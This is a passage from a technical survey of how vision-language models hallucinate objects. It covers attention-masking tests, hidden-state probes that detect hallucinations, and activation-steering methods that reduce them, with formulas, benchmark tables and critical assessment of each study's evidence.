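Wang and colleagues tested whether hallucinations depend on the image patches that receive the most attention. For each hallucinated word, they averaged its attention over layers 20 to 27, selected the image tokens with the highest values and masked the corresponding patches. The model then wrote a new response.

If the object disappeared, they classified the cause as visual uncertainty, as when a round, ceramic-looking area led the model to mention a bowl. If the object persisted, they classified the cause as contextual prior, meaning that the object usually occurs in such a scene. Two thirds of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinations in 500 images disappeared and so count as visual uncertainty, while the remaining third count as contextual prior.

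The test doesn't separate the two causes cleanly. As with ProjectAway, an incidental object may disappear just because the model generates a new caption. An object may also persist because the model responds to another ambiguous patch. Masking the same number of random patches would show how many hallucinations disappear anyway.

A related experiment suggests that this number could be high. *Focus Matters* (2026) replaces the values passed on by image tokens that receive little attention in the vision encoder with a mean. With the caption text held fixed, this lowered the log-probability of hallucinated words by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.020 for real objects, or about 14% and 2% in probability. Hallucinated words may therefore be sensitive to many changes in the image representation, not only to the loss of the patches that the model attended to most.

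### A remedy for each cause

Wang and colleagues turn the experiment into a correction procedure. They use the logit-lens consistency check to flag suspect objects in the first caption, then mask the most attended image patches for those objects and generate a second caption. If a flagged object no longer appears, masking has already corrected the error.

If the object persists, the model decodes again and adds evidence from the image directly to its word scores. Let $h_t^{\text{top}}$ be the hidden state of the image token that receives the most attention at step $t$, and let $z_t^{\text{mask}}$ be the model's ordinary word scores for the masked image. The new distribution is

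$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}\left((1-\alpha)\,W_U h_t^{\text{top}} + \alpha\, z_t^{\text{mask}}\right)$$

The first term is the logit lens applied to one patch. A lower $\alpha$ gives that patch more influence. In the earlier example of the hallucinated microwave, suppose the attended patch gives "vent" a score of 12 and "microwave" 4, while the masked image and text give them 8 and 10. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the combined scores are 9.2 for "vent" and 8.2 for "microwave".

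This only makes sense when the model is about to name an object. If the next word should be "the" or "and", evidence of a vent doesn't help. The remedy also depends on being able to read the patch as words. Neither remedy runs when the consistency check misses a hallucination.

Wang and colleagues compared the procedure with earlier methods on 500 COCO images. The table shows CHAIR_S.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Shikra-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
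|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.8% | 47.8% | 58.4% | 31.4% |
| OPERA | 42.9% | 42.1% | 38.1% | 28.0% |
| Jiang, Chen and colleagues | 32.1% | 35.4% | 32.8% | not tested |
| PAI | 29.8% | 33.2% | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 26.8% | 31.3% | 31.4% | 24.0% |

The improvement over greedy decoding is large, but PAI had already achieved most of it. The gain over PAI is 3.0 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 15 captions in 500, and 0.7 points on Qwen2-VL-7B, or three or four captions. At this sample size, a rate near 27% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the Qwen difference is negligible and the LLaVA difference could also be chance. The advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B is clearer in CHAIR_I, at 10.0% against 13.2%. Coverage on AMBER stayed about level with greedy decoding.

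The procedure generates a second caption whenever it flags an object, and a third whenever a flagged object persists. False alarms make these extra captions common. If the check wrongly flags 22% of real objects, as its results on LLaVA suggest, a caption with four real objects has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. False flags may do the caption little harm, since Che and colleagues found that zeroing eight tokens removed only about 10% of real objects, but the extra captions still take time to generate.

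PAI is also slow, because it runs the model with and without the image. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, measured 93.6 milliseconds per token for PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 69.5 for OPERA and 36.0 for the unmodified model, although Liu and colleagues describe PAI's speed as almost unchanged. At 36 milliseconds per token, generating two captions of equal length would take about 72 milliseconds per token of the final caption, and three about 108, not counting the time for the checks. Correction by regeneration therefore takes roughly as long as PAI, but the user has to wait for the first caption to finish before the final one can begin.

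### Tracing where object information travels

Li, Ye and colleagues also studied which parts of the model carry information about an object. They used 500 COCO images and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat yes-or-no questions about objects that were present. Each test has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model sees the original image, and they record the probability of "yes".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the whole image, which lowers that probability.
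3. In the patched run, the model sees the noisy image, but they replace one internal output with its value from the clean run.

The recovery rate measures how much of the lost probability returns:

$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and restoring one component raises it to 0.75, the recovery rate is 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%.

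At each layer, they restored the attention output, the output of the feed-forward network that follows it, or the hidden state to which both contribute. Attention mattered most at the last input token in the middle layers. This token's attention to the object's patches and to the object's name in the question also rose sharply around layer 15. The feed-forward networks mattered at the object's patches in early layers, at its name in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. Restoring hidden states worked best at the image tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last token from layer 18 onwards.

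These results describe how a model recognises an object that is present. Because every correct answer was "yes", restoring a component could raise the score partly by making the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Repeating the test with absent objects would show whether this happens.

Li, Ye and colleagues then reinforced the influential outputs. Their method takes the last token's attention outputs from the three layers with the highest recovery rates and adds them to the outputs of up to ten selected layers. With $a^{(l)}$ for the attention output at layer $l$, the change is

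$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda \sum_{k < l} RR_k\, a^{(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the source layers before $l$. The method rescales the result to its original length and treats the feed-forward outputs in the same way.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method lowered CHAIR_S from 52.8% to 34.6%. Recall rose from 77.3% to 78.2% and the average caption grew slightly, so shorter or more cautious captions can't explain the improvement. On Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 24.8% to 14.2%. The time per token on LLaVA was nearly unchanged, at 36.5 milliseconds.

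The choice of layers matters more than the precise recovery rates. On the adversarial POPE questions, LLaVA's accuracy was 79.0% without the method, 85.2% with it, and 84.4% when all source layers had equal weight. Restricting the method to the first ten layers gave 78.5%, and restricting it to the last ten gave 80.4%.

Its lead over PAI is uncertain. Li, Ye and colleagues measured a CHAIR_S of 38.3% for PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas the three other studies measured between 24% and 30%. A small difference in implementation could explain this gap, because PAI's results change abruptly between $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.5. PAI also kept recall at 76.9% in Li, Ye and colleagues' test, so its effective strength may have been lower there.

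### Can more attention help?

If hallucinated objects already receive as much attention as real ones, it seems odd that raising attention should help. Part of the answer is that it helps only in some layers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues applied their boost to different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Layers changed | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1% |
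| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2% |

Wang and colleagues found equal attention in layers 19 to 26, which is compatible with the finding that raising attention in those layers made almost no difference.

But hallucinated objects may not lack attention in the earlier layers either. *HaloProbe* reports that in layers 5 to 18, the model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again. Real objects are repeated more often in a caption than hallucinated ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappears. Boosting attention to the image may therefore work without correcting a deficit. It leaves less attention for the caption so far, which could weaken text inertia.

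A shift of attention from text to image can't fully explain why PAI reduces hallucination, because a uniform boost also causes that shift but increased hallucination. Liu and colleagues added 1.0 to the score of every image token, which keeps the proportions between patches, and LLaVA's CHAIR_S rose from 46.2% to 52.8%. PAI's rule widens the gaps between patches with positive scores, so how attention is distributed among patches probably matters as well as the total the image receives. However, the two boosts weren't matched in strength.

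Later methods intervene more selectively. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations where the model focuses too much on the text from those where it focuses too much on the image, and proposes balancing the two. *See Only When Needed* (2026) raises visual attention only for high-risk tokens, mainly in deeper layers. Given the layer results above, there is little reason to expect a benefit from raising attention in deeper layers, unless limiting the change to high-risk tokens alters the outcome.

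Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, apply a penalty that lowers the scores of object words when certain attention heads give the image little attention. To choose the heads, they ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads by how far attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, then switched candidates off one at a time and kept the 32 with the largest effect on those words. The penalty applies whenever these heads give the image less than 8% of their attention. Over 400 images, the penalty alone reduced CHAIR_S from 37.0% to 31.0% without shortening the captions, but the drop in CHAIR_I from 15.6% to 14.1% could be chance (p = 0.21).

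Fine-tuning the same heads and adding the penalty lowered CHAIR_S to 23.0%, but it also shortened captions from 61 to 30 words and reduced recall from 78% to 70%. In a control on 200 images, fine-tuning random heads from the same layers left CHAIR_S at 40.0%, while fine-tuning the selected heads gave 10.0%. The choice of heads therefore matters, but the size of the effect is doubtful, because fine-tuning the selected heads lowered CHAIR_S only to 26.5% on the 400 images. The training examples favoured short human captions, and Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't establish that the model uses the image better. The selected heads might partly affect how much the model writes.

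Changing attention can also make the text worse in ways that CHAIR doesn't measure. *HaloProbe* warns that such interventions often reduce fluency and introduce repetition. In one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, LLaVA originally described a garden bench with two people nearby, whom they present as hallucinated. With PAI, the caption no longer mentioned the people, but it said twice, in almost the same words, that the bench was in the middle of the scene with trees and bushes behind it.

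## Classifiers trained on hidden states

Most of the detectors discussed so far compute a hand-designed score, such as the share of attention on the image. A probe is a small classifier that instead learns from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states accompany hallucination. Probes were used on text-only language models before VLMs, for example in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023).

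### Building a probe

For captions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Let the VLM describe a few thousand images and store the hidden state $h$ of each object word at one layer.
2. Label each word as hallucinated ($y = 1$) or real ($y = 0$), usually with CHAIR.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts $y$ from $h$.
4. Test it on captions of other images.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which gives the probability of hallucination as

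$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

Suppose hidden states had two dimensions, and training gave $w = (0.5, 1)$ and $b = -1$. A word with $h = (4, 1)$ would get $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, so the probe would flag it. Many probes replace this formula with a small neural network, which can learn more complex patterns but memorises its training examples more easily.

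The choice of token matters because the model predicts an object word from the hidden state just before it, while the state at the word itself also contains the word's identity. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) joins both states into one vector. Its probe uses the hidden states of a second VLM that processes the finished text, so the probe can check a model whose weights are unavailable. Of the 33 sets of hidden states tested, the one from layer 16, in the middle of the network, worked best.

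If the labels apply to whole answers, the probe needs one vector per answer. Averaging the hidden states is simple, but it gives one wrong token in a 50-token answer only 2% of the weight. The attention-pooling probe in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* instead learns how much weight to give each token.

A probe also inherits the errors in its labels. If CHAIR counts the colour orange as a hallucinated fruit, the probe learns to flag the colour. CHAIR needs annotated images too, which the labelling method in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* avoids. It combines the confidence scores of three object detectors into a probability that the object exists:

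$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{exist}}) = -1.73 + 2.67\,c_{\text{YOLO-World}} + 1.61\,c_{\text{Grounding DINO}} + 2.27\,c_{\text{TagCLIP}}$$

The probability that the object exists is 82% if all three detectors give a confidence of 0.5, and still 15% if all three give 0.

### EnsemHalDet

Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, train a separate logistic regression detector for every layer and every attention head, then combine the best ones. Llama-3.2-11B has 40 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 40 layer detectors and 1,280 head detectors. Each detector takes its layer's hidden states or its head's outputs, averaged over all tokens of the answer.

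Before training, principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the averaged hidden states to the size of a head's output (128 numbers for Llama) by keeping the directions in which the examples differ most. The method then ranks all detectors on one part of the validation data and keeps those for the best 30 heads and 10 layers. On the other part, it adds detectors one at a time until the AUROC stops improving or it has ten. A final logistic regression combines their outputs into one probability.

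The data came from two visual question-answering benchmarks, CRAG-MM (3,874 questions) and MMMU-Pro (1,730), with 80% used for training and 10% each for validation and testing. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with a reference and labelled every wrong answer as a hallucination.

Miyazato and colleagues compared three earlier detectors. SAPLMA applies a small neural network to the last token's hidden state at one layer. MIND also uses the average over the final layer. MHAD selects informative neurons from several layers. The table reports AUROC in percent and shows only the best of MHAD's three variants.

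| Detector | CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 81.7 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 79.1 |
| MIND | 82.2 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 80.1 |
| MHAD | 85.0 | 86.7 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| Best single head | 78.7 | 84.2 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
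| Ensemble of heads | 84.3 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| Best single layer | 85.7 | 86.3 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 73.7 | 80.1 |
| Ensemble of layers | 86.0 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Ensemble of both | 84.9 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 80.2 |

On CRAG-MM, combining layers adds almost nothing to the best single layer. On MMMU-Pro it adds 1.5 to 2.5 points, but the test set has only about 170 questions and the ensemble's scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points across runs. Combining attention heads helps more, adding 3 to 6.5 points over the best single head in five of the six tests. One likely reason is that when 1,280 heads are compared on a few hundred validation answers, the top head ranks first partly by chance, and combining several heads reduces the risk of relying on a lucky one. Adding heads to the layers lowered the score in four of the six tests, which gives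 little support to the idea that the two carry complementary information.

PCA matters more than the ensemble. Without PCA, the best single layer's score on CRAG-MM fell from 85.7% to 75.5% for Llama, and by about 9 points for the other two models. CRAG-MM has about 3,100 training answers, while Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

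These detectors find wrong answers in general, including object hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to mark an answer as incorrect if it left out essential details. Under this rule, 80 to 84% of the three models' answers were labelled hallucinations, so part of the AUROC may come from recognising the easy questions. The layer ensemble also increased the time to generate an answer from 2.5 to 4.6 seconds, and extracting hidden states accounted for nearly all of the increase.

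### Predicting errors before the first word

A probe can also run before the model writes anything. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE and AMBER. GPT-4 labelled the answers, with instructions to flag only invented objects, contradictions of the reference and completely incorrect information. Its labels matched the human consensus in 97% of 200 cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated in about 6% of its answers, compared with 84% in EnsemHalDet's test, which used different questions and a different definition of hallucination.

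Kogilathota and colleagues trained small neural networks on three vectors. The average output of the vision encoder gave a mean AUROC of 69% over the eight models. At the final layer, the last image token's hidden state also gave 69%, and the last prompt token's gave 87%. For Gemma-3-12B, the last prompt token's AUROC rose from 72% at the first layer tested to 92% halfway through the model and 93% at the end. Some other models peaked before the final layer. FastVLM-7B was the exception, with only 61% at the final layer.

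Two thirds of the questions required a "yes" or "no". The model chooses its first word from the final hidden state of the last prompt token, so for these questions that vector already determines most of the answer. The prediction therefore saves only the time needed to write the answer, because the model has already done the computation behind it.

A probe on the vision encoder reached an AUROC of 79% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the encoder in these models does not receive the question. Such a probe can only learn which images tend to lead to errors, and it may partly do so by recognising which benchmark an image comes from. Kogilathota and colleagues split the pooled questions at random within each question type, so all six benchmarks probably appear in both training and test data. Training on five benchmarks and testing on the sixth would remove this shortcut.

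Results within single subject areas suggest that the probes learn more than the type of question. The AUROC was 86% for questions about attributes and for general visual understanding, but 69% for questions about knowledge and identity. It was 46%, below chance, for questions about video and time, where the models hallucinated most. The paper also gives 88% for object questions and 80% for attribute errors, but these two labels may be reversed, because another table swaps the number of questions in the two categories.

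A system could refuse the flagged questions or send them to a stronger model. At the threshold with the best F1, the probe for Gemma flagged 71% of hallucinations, and 57% of its flags were correct. Gemma hallucinated in about 11% of its answers. In 1,000 questions, the probe would flag about 134, of which 77 would lead to hallucinations and 57 to acceptable answers. About 4% of the remaining answers would be hallucinations, compared with 11% of all answers without the probe.

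### Transfer to other tasks

In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on POPE's yes-or-no questions still works on longer descriptions. They trained it on the "popular" questions and applied it unchanged to other benchmarks. The performance of a plain hidden-state probe fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions with human labels for each segment.

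A probe can learn a shortcut from POPE's popular questions. The absent objects in these questions are always common types, while the present objects can be of any type, so the answer for a less common object, such as a toaster, would almost always be "yes", whatever the image shows. A probe that learns this rule does well on POPE, but the rule doesn't help it on descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues' own probe takes the outputs of all attention heads in all layers and compresses them into 256 numbers, $z$. With $v$ for the head outputs, its training loss is

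$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIB}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid v)\, \|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The second term penalises any information about $v$ that $z$ retains, so training favours keeping only information that improves the prediction. This probe lost less performance than the plain one when transferred to other benchmarks, and it was more robust to rotated, blurred or brightened test images. The table shows AUROC in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with training and test data from the same benchmark.

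| Test data | Entropy | Plain probe | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 77.4 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| POPE, altered images | 53.1 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| AMBER questions | 62.1 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| M-HalDetect | 53.3 | 77.2 | 90.0 |
| COCO captions | 58.9 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| COCO captions, altered images | 51.0 | 63.2 | 73.8 |

The penalty appears important. Without it, the AUPRC on M-HalDetect fell from 82% to 72%, close to the plain probe's 70%. Using only some of the layers also lowered it, to 69% for layers 9 to 24 and 50% for layers 1 to 8. But VIB-Probe's 75% on COCO captions is far below its 97% on POPE, so a POPE result is a poor guide to how well a probe will detect hallucinations in captions.

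Transferring a classifier between models is even harder. Two models' hidden states may differ in length, and even if the lengths match, the same direction need not mean the same thing in both. Kogilathota and colleagues trained new probes for each model, and Sun and colleagues note that their classifier needs retraining for any other VLM.

### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as the results with VELens illustrate. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports a similar gap for questions about images with masked objects. Linear probes detected whether an object was present with 94.9% accuracy, while the model's own answers were 80.8% accurate. The paper attributes this gap to the output layer, which also gave absent objects higher scores if they often occur alongside objects in the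 image.

The gap alone doesn't establish that. The probe was trained on labelled examples of exactly this task, while the unembedding matrix has to score every possible next word. A model that answers "yes" too readily could also lose accuracy just because its threshold is wrong, whereas the probe learns its threshold during training.

A more direct test is to change the part of the model that the probe identifies and check whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues compute how strongly each head's output raises the probe's risk score. When the risk is high, they scale down the most influential heads and generate the word again. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered CHAIR_S from 59.3% to 44.9%, slightly below PAI's 46.7%. The heads therefore affect hallucination, but measuring how much selecting heads with the probe contributes would require a comparison with suppressing the same number of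 random heads.

### Object frequency and caption position

A probe can predict hallucination well without detecting a mismatch between the text and the image. Suppose 60% of the handbags a model mentions are hallucinated, but only 5% of the toilets. The hidden state at an object word identifies the word, so a probe can score well by learning the typical error rate of each object type. To check for this, researchers can train the probe on 60 of COCO's 80 object types and test it on the other 20. A probe that learned only the error rates of individual types should then perform at about chance.

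Shuffled labels test how much the probe can memorise. In the ordinary version, every training example gets a random label, and performance on correctly labelled test data should fall to about 50%. A stricter version gives each object type one random label, used in both training and testing. If the probe learns these labels easily, it can memorise object types, and a high score on the real task is less convincing. EnsemHalDet, HALP and the main experiments of VIB-Probe include neither shuffled labels nor held-out object types.

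As another control, Sun and colleagues processed the same captions with and without the image and trained classifiers on the resulting hidden states. A classifier that used only the states from the run without the image still beat their baseline, so it must have relied on the text, perhaps on how late in the caption each word appeared.

*HaloProbe* tests how much a word's position in the caption affects detection. Its classifier uses attention weights and output confidence rather than hidden states, but position can confound any probe on caption words. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, position and repetition alone gave an AUROC of 81.7%, the internal signals alone gave 92.1%, and both together gave 93.5%. When the test data contained equal numbers of real and hallucinated words at each position, the AUROC of the internal classifier fell from 92.3% to 87.7%. Position therefore explains part of the classifier's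 performance, but most of that performance remains after balancing for position.

HaloProbe trains this classifier on balanced data so that position can't serve as a shortcut, then adds position back separately. If $f$ is the balanced classifier's probability that an object is real, and $g$ is the probability based only on position and repetition, the combined probability is

$$p_{\text{real}} = \frac{f g}{f g + (1 - f)(1 - g)}$$

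For an early word with $g = 0.95$, even an $f$ of 0.3 gives a combined probability of 89%. This helps on average because early words are usually correct, but it also makes early hallucinations harder to detect. On a test set of early hallucinations and late real objects, HaloProbe classified only 62.3% of words correctly, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained on the unbalanced data.

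## Steering hidden states away from hallucination

The weights of a linear probe define a direction along which the hidden states of words for real and hallucinated objects differ. Steering methods add a vector along such a direction to the hidden states during generation to change what the model writes.

Most methods compute the vector from paired inputs:

1. Choose pairs that differ in one respect, such as the same image with a truthful and a hallucinated caption, or the same text with a clean and a noisy image.
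2. Run the model on both versions and store a hidden state from each at layer $l$. The researchers supply the caption instead of letting the model write it. This procedure, known as teacher forcing, keeps the wording under control.
3. Average the differences over all $N$ pairs to get the steering vector $v^{(l)}$.
4. Add a multiple $\alpha$ of this vector to the hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$ at each step of generation.

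With $h_i^{+}$ for the truthful or clean version of pair $i$ and $h_i^{-}$ for the other, the two formulas are

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+(l)} - h_i^{-(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde{h}_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} + \alpha\, v^{(l)}$$

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and there are two pairs of captions. The truthful captions give (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the hallucinated ones give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.5). The differences are (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −1.5), so the steering vector is their average, (1, −1). The model is about to write a word from the state (2, 3), where the first number is the score for "phone" and the second is the score for "bench". With $\alpha = 0.25$, the state becomes (2.25, 2.75) and the model still writes "bench". With $\alpha = 1$, it becomes (3, 2) and the model writes "phone". With $\alpha = 10$, it becomes (12, −7), which reflects the steering vector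 far more than the image.

Averaging removes whatever is specific to one pair, so a fixed steering vector contains no information about which objects are in a new image. At most, it can change something more general, such as how strongly the model relies on the image or how likely it is to mention another object.

### Directions for the image and the text

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2025) introduces visual and textual intervention (VTI), which steers hidden states along two fixed directions. The image direction comes from averaging over perturbed images, and VTI applies it in the vision encoder to make image features more stable. The text direction is the mean difference between truthful and hallucinated captions, and VTI adds it at every layer of the language model.

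*REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested VTI on 100 COCO images with captions of up to 512 tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 54% to 35% but hardly changed CHAIR_I (15.8% to 15.6%). On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised CHAIR_S from 31% to 35%, although it lowered CHAIR_S from 14% to 9% when captions were limited to 64 tokens. VTI also lowered Qwen's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 70.2 to 56.4.

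VISTA, from *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025), aims to keep words supported by the image from becoming less likely as the caption grows. For each input, it computes a vector by comparing hidden states with and without the image, then adds this vector to the hidden states during generation. It also uses word scores from layers before the last, where meaningful words often score highest.

SHARP (2025) probes hidden states for patterns linked to two causes of hallucination: reliance on textual expectations and a preference for the user's prompt when it conflicts with the image. It then corrects both during generation. A single mean difference would mix the two causes.

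### Removing the language component

Wu and colleagues argue that the usual steering vectors contain both visual information and the model's tendency to guess from text. Their method, REVIS, estimates the two separately. The raw visual vector compares the same true caption with and without the image:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \mathbb{E}\left[h(\text{image, true caption}) - h(\text{no image, true caption})\right]$$

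The language vector uses no images. It compares a hallucinated caption with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here":

$$v_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\left[h(\text{no image, false caption}) - h(\text{no image, refusal})\right]$$

REVIS then subtracts the part of the visual vector $v_{\text{raw}}$ that lies along the language vector $v_{\text{prior}}$, using the same projection as ProjectAway with $\alpha = 1$. The result is the steering vector, $v_{\text{vis}}$. For example, if $v_{\text{raw}} = (3, 1)$ and $v_{\text{prior}} = (1, 1)$, REVIS subtracts $2v_{\text{prior}}$, which leaves $v_{\text{vis}} = (1, -1)$, at right angles to the language vector.

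Wu and colleagues computed these vectors from 100 examples. They add the result at one layer only, and only when the hidden state points too far away from it:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \begin{cases} h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{vis}} & \text{if } -\cos(h_t, v_{\text{vis}}) > \tau \\ h_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

REVIS chooses the layer and the threshold $\tau$ using a second set of 100 images with yes-or-no questions. It searches backwards from the last layer for one where wrong answers get higher risk scores than correct ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it chose layer 27, close to the output.

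Their main evidence for the projection is that it makes steering more stable. With the raw vector, the model broke down at $\alpha \approx 0.7$, and CHAIR fell to zero because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing. With the projected vector, the model remained stable at much higher values. However, projection also shortens the vector, from 3.2 to 1.4 in the example above, so the same $\alpha$ moves the hidden state less than half as far. Comparing the two vectors at equal length would show how much of the stability comes from removing the language component.

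The effect of stronger steering suggests what the vector represents. At $\alpha = 1.1$, LLaVA-1.5 added details such as a yellow racquet and a white shirt to its description of a young tennis player. At $\alpha = 1.5$, its entire response was "image.jpg)". Wu and colleagues speculate that the vector encodes the abstract concept of an image. That would fit its construction, since the examples used to construct $v_{\text{raw}}$ have only the presence of an image in common.

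The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. On Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_S was 25% with steering at layer 27 but 32% at layer 26, slightly worse than no steering. On LLaVA-1.5, moving from layer 30 to layer 31 raised CHAIR_S from 30% to 51% and CHAIR_I from 14% to 48%. Wu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.6$ for all of Qwen's other layers, so those layers might work better with a different strength.

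The threshold matters more for some models than for others. Removing it, so that REVIS steers at every step, did not change CHAIR_S on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-NeXT, it raised CHAIR_S from 26% to 34%, higher than the unmodified model's 30%, and LLaVA-1.5 got stuck repeating the word "until". With the threshold, REVIS took about 0.025 seconds per token on Qwen2.5-VL, the same as ordinary decoding.

### Choosing a vector for each question

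In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the best steering direction depends on what the question is about. They grouped questions from AMBER and the multiple-choice benchmark SEED into four clusters by meaning. For each cluster, they averaged the difference in attention-head outputs between correct and incorrect answers.

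When a user asks a question, their method (DMAS) finds the cluster with the most similar questions and uses its vector. A second, fixed vector compares clean images with noisy ones. DMAS adds each vector only to the heads where it is largest:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l,g)} = a^{(l,g)} + \alpha\, M_f^{(l,g)} D_f^{(l,g)} + \beta\, M_v^{(l,g)} D_v^{(l,g)}$$

Here $a^{(l,g)}$ is the output of head $g$ in layer $l$, $D_f$ is the selected vector and $D_v$ is the fixed visual vector. The masks $M_f$ and $M_v$ are 1 for the selected heads and 0 for the others.

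For the visual contrast, Yin and colleagues paired the clean image with a list of objects that a detector had found in it, and the noisy image with a list of absent objects. The resulting vector therefore reflects a difference in truthfulness as well as in image quality.

On LLaVA-1.5, DMAS lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 30.8%. The truthfulness vector alone lowered it to 34.2%, and the visual vector alone to 42.4%. DMAS chooses among clusters by the text of the question, so if the captioning prompt is the same for every image, it acts as a fixed vector, and choosing among clusters can't explain this result.

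The choice can matter on MME, a benchmark with varied yes-or-no questions, where DMAS did better than a single combined vector. Yin and colleagues report a gain of 94.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 over four of its tasks, from 565.3 to 660.0. In another of their experiments, the unmodified model scored 605.0 with greedy decoding, which would reduce the gain to 55.0 points.

### Computing a vector for each token

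*Hallucination-aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIRE, which trains a small network to compute the steering vector and leaves the VLM's weights unchanged. To train the network, HIRE compares the hidden states of the same text paired with a clean image and with a noisy one.

The network has two encoders. One learns a representation $s_t$ of what the token means, which should be similar for both images. The other learns a representation $u_t$ that separates the clean version from the noisy one. With $\delta$ for the average difference between the two versions in the second representation, and $D$ for the network that converts both representations back into a hidden state, the steering vector is

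$$\Delta_t = D(s_t,\, u_t + \delta) - D(s_t,\, u_t - \delta)$$

The shift $\delta$ is the same for every token in a layer, but the resulting vector also depends on $s_t$ and $u_t$, so it can differ between "bench" and "phone". A second small network, the router, predicts from an early hidden state whether a token needs editing. Suo and colleagues generated several captions per image with different editing decisions, then trained the router to prefer the decisions that produced the caption with the lowest CHAIR_I.

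On LLaVA-1.5, HIRE lowered CHAIR_S from 51.3% to 30.2% and CHAIR_I from 16.8% to 9.7%, and raised coverage on AMBER from 44.5% to 49.9%. On InstructBLIP, it lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 39.0%. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ increased hallucination, as one would expect if the direction is related to hallucination.

The router mainly saves computation. On LLaVA-1.5, editing every token gave almost the same CHAIR_S (30.4%) as using the router, but increased computation over the unmodified model by 59% rather than 15%. CHAIR_S was 37.0% with only the encoder for meaning and 48.6% with only the encoder meant to isolate hallucination, so most of the improvement doesn't require a separate representation of hallucination.

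### Using the evidence in one image

Vision-Language Introspection (VLI), by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Introspection*, computes a new vector from the image itself whenever it detects a high risk:

1. Compare the next-word probabilities with and without the image. Continue only if they differ by more than a set threshold.
2. Find the word whose probability the image raises most, as a ratio.
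3. Use selected attention heads to find the part of the image connected with that word.
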